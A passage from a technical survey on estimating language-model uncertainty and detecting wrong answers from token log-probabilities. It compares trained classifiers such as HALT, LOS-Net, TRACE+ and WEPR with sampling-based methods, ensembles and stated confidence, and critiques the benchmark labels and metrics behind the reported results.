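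Cochran checked this on the 100 MATH-500 problems for which the program had retained Qwen's chains. Scoring the chain's own answer instead of the majority answer lowered final entropy's AUROC from 0.772 to 0.698. The violation count's AUROC stayed at 0.660, so final entropy's lead shrank from 0.112 to 0.038. The replacement label also has a weakness, because about a third of the chains were truncated and may not have stated an answer. The original label is appropriate for a system that returns the majority answer, but the lower AUROC is more relevant if the system returns the chain.

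A token-probability score from one trace doesn't have this problem, because the label doesn't depend on extra samples. The score can still share a bias with the label, as when ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong and the score rises with length. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that any correlation between labelling errors and the score systematically distorts the AUROC. They also tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when they came from a language-model judge.

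## Supervised studies: classifiers trained on log-probability sequences

Small classifiers that use the log-probabilities of one answer count as single-generation methods here, but a researcher must first train them on answers whose correctness is known.

Static scores also need labelled answers if a developer wants to set a threshold or convert the scores to calibrated probabilities, but neither step changes how the scores rank answers. A trained classifier learns its ranking from the labels, so it can also learn their flaws. For example, if word-overlap labels mark long correct answers as wrong, the classifier may learn that long answers are more likely to be wrong. The classifiers researchers have tested range from nine fitted parameters to about five million.

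### HALT's input and network

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, treat the log-probabilities of an answer as a time series. The input at each step contains 20 log-probabilities: that of the answer's own token and those of the 19 most likely alternatives. It also contains five features computed from them:

- the average of the 20 log-probabilities
- the rank of the answer's token among the candidates
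- the entropy of the 20 candidates, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1
- the entropy of the alternatives alone, without the answer's token
- the change since the previous step in $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer's token.

In the three-token answer, the last feature is +0.56 nats at step 2 and −0.37 at step 3. The entropy of the alternatives is 1.10, 0.64 and 1.03 nats at the three steps. It is highest at step 1, even though the model gave its chosen token a 97% probability there, because the three alternatives are equally likely. The entropy of the alternatives is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty by itself, but it added more to HALT's performance than any of the other four features.

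The classifier is a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network with about 5 million parameters. It processes the steps one at a time and updates a memory vector at each one. Half of the network runs from the start of the answer to the end and the other half runs backwards, so HALT can't score an answer until it is complete. HALT then averages the memory vectors of the 15% of steps where they are largest (30 steps for a 200-token answer), and a final layer turns the average into a probability of error.

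### Results on ten kinds of task

The researchers built a benchmark, HUB, by sorting labelled responses from four existing datasets into ten clusters. They trained HALT on 60,008 responses from four clusters (chat, question answering, summarisation and turning data into text) and held out the other six. However, they chose the network's settings and decision threshold using validation examples from all ten clusters, so the six were not completely new. In the held-out clusters, the validation and test examples came from different source datasets.

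The main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for right answers and wrong answers. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers assigned to the class that belong to it) and recall (the share of answers belonging to the class that are assigned to it). Unlike AUROC, macro F1 depends on the threshold used to classify answers as right or wrong.

HALT had an overall macro F1 of 0.670 with log-probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B. A logistic regression, the best classifier that used only aggregate statistics of each response, reached 0.430. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that aggregate statistics discard useful information about how uncertainty develops.

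The size of that gap is misleading. The paper reports that random guesses in the right proportions would score 0.507, so the logistic regression did worse than guessing. A badly placed threshold can cause this even if the ranking is useful. On RAGTruth, one of the source datasets, HALT beat perplexity by 0.40 in macro F1 (0.657 to 0.260) but by only 0.08 in AUROC (0.707 to 0.630). The paper gives no AUROC for the logistic regression, so it isn't clear how much better HALT ranks answers than the best aggregate classifier does.

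Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.56 on the HUB test set, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so length doesn't explain HALT's performance. The type of task could explain some of it, because the share of wrong answers ranges from 29% in the question answering cluster to 80% in the world knowledge cluster. Scoring every answer by its cluster's error rate would give an AUROC of 0.68, without separating right from wrong answers within any cluster. HALT's input doesn't include the cluster, but the log-probabilities could indicate the kind of text.

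Results within each cluster avoid this problem. The table gives macro F1 for the six held-out clusters. The text classifier is ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same training responses.

| Held-out cluster | Perplexity | Text classifier | HALT with Llama-3.1-8B | HALT with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 0.242 | 0.431 | 0.768 | 0.327 |
| Code generation | 0.431 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.397 |
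| Commonsense | 0.333 | 0.534 | 0.567 | 0.413 |
| Mathematical | 0.441 | 0.541 | 0.727 | 0.629 |
| Symbolic | 0.246 | 0.586 | 0.654 | 0.498 |
| World knowledge | 0.445 | 0.528 | 0.769 | 0.585 |

With Llama, HALT beats the text classifier in all six clusters, which suggests that log-probabilities contain information the classifier couldn't get from the words. But the comparison is also between models of different sizes, because HALT's input comes from a model with 8 billion parameters and ModernBERT has about 150 million.

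With Qwen, HALT beats the text classifier in only two of the six clusters. The difference between the two versions on the 250 algorithmic problems, 0.768 against 0.327, is too large to be due to chance. Either how well HALT generalises to new tasks depends heavily on which model supplies the log-probabilities, or settings tuned mainly on Llama work badly for Qwen. On code, the average entropy of the alternatives, a static score, did better than both versions (0.667).

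### Order in time or richer input

HALT receives more numbers per step than a static score does, and it receives the steps in order. Shapiro and colleagues varied the number of log-probabilities per step and found a macro F1 of 0.593 with one, 0.635 with five, 0.658 with ten and 0.670 with 20. HALT therefore has most of its lead over the logistic regression even with a single log-probability per step.

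The rest of the lead may not come from the order of the steps. A network that processes every step can also count unlikely tokens or pick out extreme values, and neither depends on order. Only the last of the five computed features measures change between steps, and adding it raised macro F1 by 0.010. The paper doesn't report the direct test, which would be to shuffle the steps of every answer, retrain the network and compare the results.

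Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, ran this test on a similar network that labels individual words in RAGTruth responses as supported or hallucinated:

| Classifier | AUROC for single words |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each word separately | 0.730 |
| Neural network on each word separately | 0.765 |
| Bidirectional GRU, words shuffled | 0.791 |
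| Bidirectional GRU, words in order | 0.840 |

Order accounts for 0.049 of the 0.110 gain, or 44%. But order is especially useful in this task because hallucinated words come in runs. The word after a hallucinated word was also hallucinated 90% of the time, while the word after a supported one was hallucinated only 0.6% of the time. A network can therefore use a clear signal at one word to label its neighbours. This fits a finding Itkin cites from *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) that entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated span with an AUROC near 0.8, but later tokens only about as well as chance. The 44% can't be carried over to HALT, because HALT gives one label to the whole answer and so has no neighbouring labels to fill in. Another reason is that Itkin's features come from other models that read the finished text, not from the log-probabilities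 of the model that wrote it.

### Text that another model wrote

HUB's responses come from many sources, so Llama-3.1-8B may not have written a given response. To get log-probabilities, the researchers used teacher forcing, in which they ran each finished response through Llama and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. These log-probabilities measure how predictable the text is to Llama, not how uncertain the original writer was.

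This affects the boundary question because the log-probabilities are a by-product of generation only when Llama scores its own answer. When it scores another model's answer, as in most of the HUB evidence, it is an auxiliary language model. Teacher forcing also lets a classifier learn the style of the model that wrote the answer. Itkin found that features from an outside language model partly tracked which model had written the text. If right and wrong responses tend to come from different models, a classifier could do better on the benchmark by recognising the model, but this would not help it check the answers of a single model.

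Shapiro and colleagues also tested HALT on answers that Llama generated itself. The AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), 0.65 on both CoQA and HotpotQA, 0.66 on questions about film roles, and 0.59 on XSUM (one-sentence news summaries). HALT evidently works on more than teacher-forced text, but all of these values except the one for SQuAD are within the usual range for static scores.

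### LOS-Net and the unchosen tokens

*Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of training from the effect of richer input more cleanly. Its classifier, LOS-Net, is a transformer (the type of network used in language models) with about 1 million parameters. At each step, LOS-Net takes the language model's largest probabilities in descending order, along with the probability and rank of the token the language model produced. Sorting makes the input independent of the language model's vocabulary but discards which token each probability belongs to.

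LOS-Net was trained on 10,000 answers per dataset and compared with classifiers given only the produced token's probability and rank. The untrained scores are averages, minima and maxima of the produced tokens' probabilities or logits. In IMDB, the language model labels film reviews by sentiment, and in Movies it answers questions about who played a given role. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and dataset | Best untrained score | Best classifier without the alternatives | LOS-Net |
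|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| Mistral-7B, Movies | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.722 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.570 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3-8B, Movies | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3-8B, IMDB | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.906 |

Including the probabilities of the alternatives adds between 0.015 and 0.059. The gain from training is very large on IMDB and small or absent elsewhere. One possible reason is that IMDB answers are sentiment labels from a fixed list. If the model is wrong more often when it answers "positive", a classifier that can recognise the label from its typical probabilities will predict errors without measuring uncertainty. The untrained scores also don't include entropy or total surprisal, so the table may overstate the benefit of training.

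LOS-Net normally uses the top 1,000 probabilities, but cutting this to 10 changed its AUROC only slightly. HALT also gains less from additional candidates after about the first ten, so these classifiers lose little performance when an interface returns only 10 or 20 log-probabilities.

### TRACE and the location of spikes

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to preserve the local spikes in uncertainty that an average would dilute. They first define a score that needs no training:

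$$R=0.40\,D+0.40\,M+0.20\,\frac{\sum_t s_t}{n^{1/4}}$$

$D$ summarises the token entropies, giving more weight to early steps, and $M$ is the highest entropy over any window of four tokens. The last term lies between total and average surprisal. For a 16-token answer, it divides the total by 2, whereas an average would divide it by 16. The confidence in the answer is $e^{-R}$, and the weights are the same for every task and model.

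To show that local peaks in uncertainty matter, the study sorted answers by their mean uncertainty and then by how far the largest peak rose above that mean. Among answers with low mean uncertainty, 22% were wrong if the peak was small and 55% if it was large. In the middle group the shares were 59% and 84%, and in the high group 85% and 90%. The comparison doesn't match answers by length, so length may account for some of the difference.

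Moving the uncertainty values to other positions in the answer lowered TRACE's average AUROC from 0.772 to 0.755. The position of a spike in uncertainty therefore contributes something to the score's ranking ability, but most of that ability remains without it.

TRACE+, the trained version, is a logistic regression with eight inputs and an intercept. The inputs are the entropy of the first three tokens, the mean entropy, the logarithm of the answer's length, the slope of the entropy curve, and two versions of entropy and two of surprisal, all weighted towards early steps. None of them is a peak or maximum, although the paper presents TRACE+ as a method for locating spikes. Xu and colleagues fitted it on 35% of the answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

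The main test compared both versions with 19 other scores on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to questions from MLQA (multilingual reading comprehension), SVAMP, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The researchers used the same labelled split to convert every score to a probability, then computed the Brier score.

| Score | Average AUROC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.734 | 0.168 |
| Highest entropy in a window | 0.754 | 0.159 |
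| Total surprisal | 0.758 | 0.149 |
| TRACE | 0.772 | 0.154 |
| TRACE+ | 0.792 | 0.137 |

TRACE+ had the best averages but the highest AUROC on only one of the four datasets, TriviaQA. Total surprisal did better on MLQA, scores from beam search did better on SVAMP, and a score that weights tokens by relevance to the meaning did better on TruthfulQA.

On seven other models, TRACE+ averaged 0.817, compared with 0.764 for the best other score on each model. It scored highest in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Much of its average lead comes from one combination, Qwen2-57B on SVAMP, where TRACE+ scored 0.848 and the best alternative scored 0.567. The median lead over the best alternative across the 21 combinations was 0.020.

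Some of the labels are doubtful. Qwen3-32B averaged 24% accuracy over three datasets, and its Brier scores on SVAMP were 0.02 or lower, which together imply that only about 2% of its SVAMP answers were labeled correct. A model of this size can solve SVAMP's simple arithmetic word problems, so the labels probably reflect truncated answers or a failure to extract the final number.

Most of the gain from training seems to come from using length. Fitting the weights of TRACE's three terms raised the AUROC only from 0.772 to 0.778. Removing length from TRACE+ lowered it from 0.792 to 0.757, below untrained TRACE, while removing the slope made no difference on these four datasets. When Xu and colleagues grouped answers by length, TRACE+ led TRACE by 0.011 on short and medium answers and tied with it on long ones, at 0.741. MARS, another score that weights tokens by meaning, did better on long answers,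 at 0.752, although they describe TRACE+ as the strongest method in every group.

Another analysis compared errors in a single number, name or claim with correct answers matched by task and length. TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.805, TRACE 0.796 and the best other score 0.778. TRACE+ did much better on errors in numbers (0.927) than on false factual claims (0.607), but there were only 65 false claims.

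Training can also make the ranking worse when labels are scarce. TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.739 when fitted on 5% of the answers, and it didn't overtake TRACE until it was fitted on 20%. In TruthfulQA, 86 of the 817 answers are labeled correct, so a 5% sample contains about four correct answers.

### A weight for each rank

WEPR, the learned version of Entropy Production Rate (EPR, the mean token entropy) from Moslonka and colleagues, ignores order completely. It splits each step's entropy into the contributions of the top $K$ candidates, $c_{k,t}=-p_{t,k}\log_2 p_{t,k}$, and gives each rank two weights, one for its average and one for its maximum:

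$$\text{WEPR}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\beta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k c_{k,t}\Big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k\max_t c_{k,t}$$

In the three-token answer, the top candidate contributes 0.50 of the 1.46 bits at step 2, and the third candidate contributes 0.22. Plain EPR counts a bit from either rank equally, while WEPR can give more weight to the rank that better predicts errors. With $K=15$, a logistic regression fits 31 weights using answers labelled right or wrong.

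After training on TriviaQA, WEPR reached AUROCs of 0.820 to 0.858 on held-out questions from that dataset, an average of 0.069 higher than EPR across four models. The gain does not come from the order of the steps, because shuffling them does not change WEPR's averages or maxima. The gain levelled off at eight to ten log-probabilities per step.

The bracketed part of the formula also gives a score for each token, which a program can display as the model generates text. Moslonka and colleagues showed 334 of these token scores to annotators, and the majority judged 78.1% of them acceptable. This figure measures how users perceive the scores, not how accurately the scores locate errors. The classifier was trained without token-level labels, and the annotators didn't rate a simpler alternative such as plain entropy.

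A retrieval system could search again or warn the user when WEPR suggests that the model is answering without the relevant pages. In the financial test, WEPR detected missing pages with AUROCs of 0.818 to 0.936 without any financial training data, compared with 0.731 to 0.910 for EPR. Each value comes from only about 100 answers, so an AUROC of 0.85 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.08.

### New tasks, new models and the cost of retraining

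| Classifier | Fitted parameters | New task, no retraining | New model, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE+ | 9 | Average AUROC 0.787, against 0.792 when fitted on the task itself | Not tested |
| WEPR | 31 | Average lead over EPR falls from 0.069 to 0.040 on WebQuestions | Not tested |
| LOS-Net | About 1 million | Does not beat simple probability scores | Does not beat simple probability scores |
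| HALT | About 5 million | Macro F1 of 0.48 to 0.77 on held-out clusters | Macro F1 falls from 0.670 to 0.540 |

The two smallest classifiers kept an advantage on new tasks, but the table doesn't prove that small classifiers transfer better, because the studies use different data and measures. Calibration did not transfer when Xu and colleagues fitted TRACE+ on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. Its Brier score was 0.347 on MLQA, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting a 50% chance of being right. On TruthfulQA it was 0.212, while a constant forecast equal to the share of right answers would have scored 0.094. The classifier had learned how often answers were right in the other datasets, and that frequency was wrong for the new one.

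The kind of input also affects transfer. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) examined RouteLLM, a classifier that predicts from a numerical representation of the question. After training on MMLU-Pro, it failed on TriviaQA, whose questions have quite different representations. The average token log-probability worked on both datasets. A classifier trained on log-probabilities at least has input that contains information about the answer.

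Transferring a classifier to another language model is harder, because models differ in how their probabilities relate to accuracy. The version of HALT trained on Llama had a macro F1 of 0.540 on Qwen's log-probabilities, and the reverse transfer scored 0.51, almost the same as random guessing. Shapiro and colleagues give no AUROC for these tests, so a shifted threshold could again account for some of the poor performance. Training a separate HALT classifier for each model worked better, with macro F1 scores between 0.593 and 0.670 across eight models of 360 million to 70 billion parameters.

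Retraining takes little computation. HALT trains in 10 to 25 minutes on one data-centre GPU, and LOS-Net trained in 4 to 18 minutes on each hallucination dataset. After less than a minute of further training, a LOS-Net already trained on another model or dataset beat the best untrained baseline in 15 of 18 transfers between models and 15 of 18 between datasets.

Labels can cost much more than the computation. With teacher forcing, a developer can reuse the same labelled responses for every new model, because their correctness doesn't depend on which model processes them. But a classifier meant to check a model's own answers needs labels for those answers, so the developer has to label new answers for each new model. An automatic judge can do this cheaply if the questions have reference answers. For reports, advice and other open-ended text, a person may have to check each response.

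## Comparisons with repeated sampling, ensembles and asking the model

A developer can compare several answers to a question without knowing which of them is right, so scores based on disagreement don't require labelled training examples. However, each new question requires several answers or several models. Asking the model how confident it is avoids both requirements, but the developer then relies on the model's assessment of itself.

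### Agreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead of strings. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the calculation in three steps:

1. Sample several answers, usually ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. A smaller language model estimates whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
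3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

In the discrete version, which needs only the text, a group's probability is its share of the samples. If $n_c$ of the $N$ answers fall into group $c$, then

$$H_{\text{SE}}=-\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\ln\frac{n_c}{N}$$

Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked which city hosted the 1904 Olympic Games:

| Meaning | Wordings | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | "St. Louis" (3), "Saint Louis, Missouri" (2), "It was St. Louis" (1) | 6 |
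| Paris | "Paris" (2) | 2 |
| London | "London" (1) | 1 |
| Chicago | "Chicago" (1) | 1 |

The semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 1.09 nats. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give 1.70 nats, so 0.61 nats come from phrasing.

If these shares match the model's probabilities, the wording "St. Louis" has a probability of 0.3, so a greedy trace of it has a surprisal of 1.20 nats. The meaning has a probability of 0.6, or a surprisal of only 0.51 nats. One trace doesn't contain the probabilities of other wordings of the same meaning, so it isn't enough to calculate the meaning's total probability.

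Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. The share of samples that agree with that answer, 60% in the example, can serve as a confidence score. This score doesn't reflect how the other 40% are divided, and it is easiest to use when a program can match the answers exactly, as with numbers.

SelfCheckGPT suits longer texts because it scores each sentence separately: it checks the sentence against each further sample and averages the results. If 16 of 20 samples contradict the sentence giving a poet's date of birth and two contradict the sentence saying she wrote sonnets, the sentences would score 0.8 and 0.1. Semantic entropy over the whole biographies would be less useful, because one different detail is enough to put two texts in different groups.

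Sampling can also miss a model's uncertainty. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, ten samples all agree in 35% of cases, and the discrete semantic entropy is then zero. A trace of a short answer would give the 0.9 probability directly. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the sampled score describes a set of answers rather than any one of them. In the Olympic example, a user who receives "Paris" gets the same score of 1.09 nats as one who receives "St. Louis".

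Repeated sampling also misses errors that the model makes every time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that the average token log-probability could catch some of these errors, since a model might repeat an answer and still give its tokens low probabilities. But if every sample has the same meaning, that meaning probably has a high total probability. Low token probabilities would then mostly reflect a choice between wordings, unless the samples were drawn at a low temperature that hid other answers.

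### Disagreement between versions of a model

An ensemble answers the same question with several models, such as copies of one network that started training from different random weights. Let $p_k$ be the distribution over answers from model $k$ of $K$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these distributions. The entropy of the average has two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)$$

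The first part is the average uncertainty within each model. The second is the disagreement between models, which is zero only if they all give the same distribution. Take the coin toss and the obscure poet from the discussion of chance and ignorance, with an ensemble of two models:

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
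| Heads or tails? | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Which of two villages? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the poet example, each model's trace has zero entropy, and ten samples from the same model all agree. Only comparing the two models shows that the training data did not determine the answer. This is why researchers use ensembles to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the term that Aichberger and colleagues leave out of their measure.

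The estimate can still fail in two ways. If neither model knows about the poet and both assign 50/50 probabilities, their disagreement is zero, and the formula classifies the question as a coin toss. Their disagreement is also zero if both learned the same false village from the same data. The proof by Tomov and colleagues therefore applies to ensembles too.

Less compute-intensive ways to get several versions of a model include Monte Carlo dropout and training several small sets of extra weights for one shared network. Ou and colleagues classify conventional ensembles and dropout as resource-intensive methods that need full training and access to the model's internals. Their experiments, the largest recent comparison, include neither, so they provide no evidence on whether disagreement between models detects errors better than a single trace does.

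### Asking the model for a number

When a model states its confidence after its answer, the number can depend on everything it has written, and it describes how likely the answer is to be true rather than how likely each token is to come next. A model could therefore assign high probabilities to the tokens of a common misconception and still state low confidence in it.

A related method, P(True), asks the model in a second call whether its answer is true and uses the probability the model gives to "True" as its confidence score, so it needs log-probabilities. The version that Kossen and colleagues test also puts sampled answers in the prompt, which makes it a multi-sample method.

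In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested chat models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. A plausible reason is that training on human feedback had damaged the calibration of the token probabilities.

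By 2026 the general claim had weakened. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated in instruction-tuned models, and that either kind of confidence can be well calibrated when the other is not. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions. Two models had lower Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random baseline, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. The benchmark doesn't test token probabilities, so its results don't show whether the 2023 advantage persists in frontier models.

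Ou and colleagues compared the two directly, but only in small open-weight models. The table gives the expected calibration error on TriviaQA when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Sequence probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Stated confidence and sequence probability are each better calibrated for two of the four models. On GSM8K, when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.07 and sequence probability had one of 0.82. That gap is mostly due to length, because the probability of a long chain is almost zero even when its answer is right. The calibration error of sequence probability is therefore close to the model's accuracy, which was about 83%.

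Changing the prompt doesn't reliably fix overconfidence, according to the review in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Training can be more effective. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after training that rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors, a model that had been confident when wrong became uncertain instead, and its reasoning did not become less accurate.

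### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues ran the most direct test of G-NLL, the total surprisal of the greedy answer. They compared it with five entropy measures, including three versions of semantic entropy, that each used ten sampled answers. Six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SVAMP and Natural Questions, first in short phrases and then in full sentences.

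G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best ten-sample measure. It ranked first in 13 of 18 comparisons, although most of those leads weren't statistically significant individually. Ten of the 13 were among the 12 comparisons on short phrases. On full sentences, G-NLL ranked first in only three of six comparisons, and its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.65. The 12 short-phrase comparisons aren't fully independent, because they consist of six sets of answers that the researchers labelled twice, once by word overlap and once with a language model as judge.

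G-NLL did worse in all three comparisons on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The gaps were small for short phrases (0.792 against 0.799 with word-overlap labels) and larger for full sentences (0.562 against 0.600). This model was the closest of the six to a deployed chat assistant, which is a reason for caution about the average.

The June 2026 study by Ou and colleagues covers more kinds of rival methods. One of them, Deg, averages how dissimilar the sampled answers are to one another. In the Olympic example, Deg would be 0.58 if answers with the same meaning counted as identical and all others as unrelated. The table gives AUROCs.

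| Model and task | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Deg | SelfCheckGPT | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TriviaQA | 0.618 | 0.769 | 0.814 | 0.796 | 0.523 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.597 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA with reasoning | 0.692 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.635 |
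| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA with reasoning | 0.654 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K with reasoning | 0.708 | 0.742 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K with reasoning | 0.664 | 0.735 | 0.872 | 0.903 | 0.715 |

When the models answer without reasoning, sequence probability performs similarly to the sampling methods for the smaller Qwen model and clearly better for the larger one. This agrees with the earlier benchmark results on short answers, where the Calibrated Entropy Score and first-token confidence did about as well as sampling.

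The ranking reverses when the same model reasons before answering. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of sequence probability falls from 0.847 to 0.654, while that of semantic entropy rises from 0.753 to 0.862. The sequence probability of a long chain depends on every choice of wording in it, whereas semantic entropy compares sampled answers and can largely ignore those choices. Four versions of CoT-UQ, a method designed for reasoning chains, reached AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.56 in the same test.

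The Llama results without reasoning, where sampling wins by 0.15 to 0.24, may not be a real exception for short answers, because the outputs may have been long. For Llama-3.2-3B, sequence probability has a Brier score and a calibration error of 0.52, nearly the same as the model's accuracy of about 53%. All three numbers would coincide if every output had a probability near zero, which is unlikely for an output as short as a name or a date. The model probably continued writing after the answer, in which case these rows also measure the effect of length.

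Semantic entropy scores about 0.14 lower than Deg on GSM8K with reasoning, so a comparison that includes only entropy measures, like the G-NLL test, can understate how well sampling works. Length may again be responsible, because this version of semantic entropy weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, and a difference of 5 nats in log-probability between two long chains gives one about 150 times the weight of the other.

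Neither sequence probability nor the sampling methods worked well on code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, sequence probability, semantic entropy and Deg all had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.48 for Qwen3-4B without reasoning. Two correct programs can look very different, and models trained to compare the meanings of sentences may not recognise that the programs do the same thing. Stated confidence reached 0.66 in the same setting but only 0.41 for Llama-3.2-1B, so asking the model was not a general solution. Each of these values has a standard error of about 0.05.

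Sampling also worked poorly on DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in the study. On TriviaQA, Deg's AUROC was 0.573 and SelfCheckGPT's was 0.479. The calibration figures suggest that the samples agreed on nearly every question, including most of the 21% or so that the model got wrong, so the scores were too similar to rank the answers. Ou and colleagues didn't test token probabilities on this model, so it isn't known whether a trace would have done better.

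### Decision points along a chain

A trace records the probabilities of the tokens that the model could have chosen at each step, but not where those choices would have led. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, find out by resampling. They start with one greedy chain of reasoning. At each position $t$, they take every candidate token with a probability of at least 0.05, generate $S$ continuations from it at a temperature of 1, and record the final answers. The distribution over final answers at that position is

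$$o_t(a)=\sum_w\tilde p_t(w)\,\frac{n_w(a)}{S}$$

Here $\tilde p_t(w)$ is the rescaled probability of candidate $w$, and $n_w(a)$ is the number of its continuations that end in answer $a$.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at each of two positions, so the token entropy is 0.67 nats at both. At the first position, 90% of continuations end in answer A whichever token the model picks. At the second, 90% of continuations end in A after one token and 90% end in B after the other. The choice of token affects the answer only at the second position, but the next-token probabilities don't distinguish the two positions.

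Bigelow and colleagues applied this to 100 multiple-choice questions from a small version of MMLU. They resampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With enough samples, the answer distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and then changed suddenly at a few forking points, sometimes after a single token. If forks are this rare, most high-entropy tokens in a chain probably have little effect on the answer. That would explain why Zhang and colleagues found that token entropy barely predicted whether an answer would remain stable.

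Much of the apparent movement in curves based on few samples was noise. The difference between repeated estimates fell almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of samples, as expected when the distribution is fixed and only the draws vary. For an answer with a 50% share, the standard error is 0.22 with five samples and 0.035 with 200. This strengthens the concern that many rises in Zhao's five-sample entropy curves came from sampling rather than from the model.

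The experiments used 1.77 billion tokens, about nine million per chain. To reduce this number, Bigelow and colleagues detected the sudden changes and pooled the counts between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, pooling was as accurate as collecting 3.3 times as many samples, although slightly worse than the raw counts at the largest forks. Skipping positions was less successful. Resampling every 16 tokens instead of every four more than doubled the error near forking points. Even the reduced version requires far too much computation for routine use. The experiments also measured how accurately resampling can recover the forks, not whether forks predict wrong answers.

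### Cheaper substitutes for sampling

Most of the computation in semantic entropy goes into generating the samples. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) explains that the model has to produce tokens one after another, so the computation grows with the number of answers times their length. Ten answers also require 45 pairwise comparisons of meaning, but a much smaller model can process these in batches. Kossen and colleagues put the total at five to ten times the computation needed for an ordinary answer. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

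Semantic entropy probes are trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. Kossen and colleagues first computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers to each training question. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from a hidden state whether the entropy was high or low, which requires no correctness labels. On short answers to new kinds of question, the probes' AUROCs were 0.08 to 0.11 higher than those of probes trained on correctness, but below those of the sampling methods.

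Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, propose another way to account for meaning using a single generation. They use the model's vocabulary vectors to group tokens with similar meanings, then add up the probabilities within the group. If "big" has a probability of 0.50 and "huge" has 0.40, the group has 0.90, while "small" would remain separate. They report performance comparable to leading methods with much less computation. The method solves only part of the problem of paraphrase, because grouping tokens at one position can't merge "Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris".

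### Sampling only when it is needed

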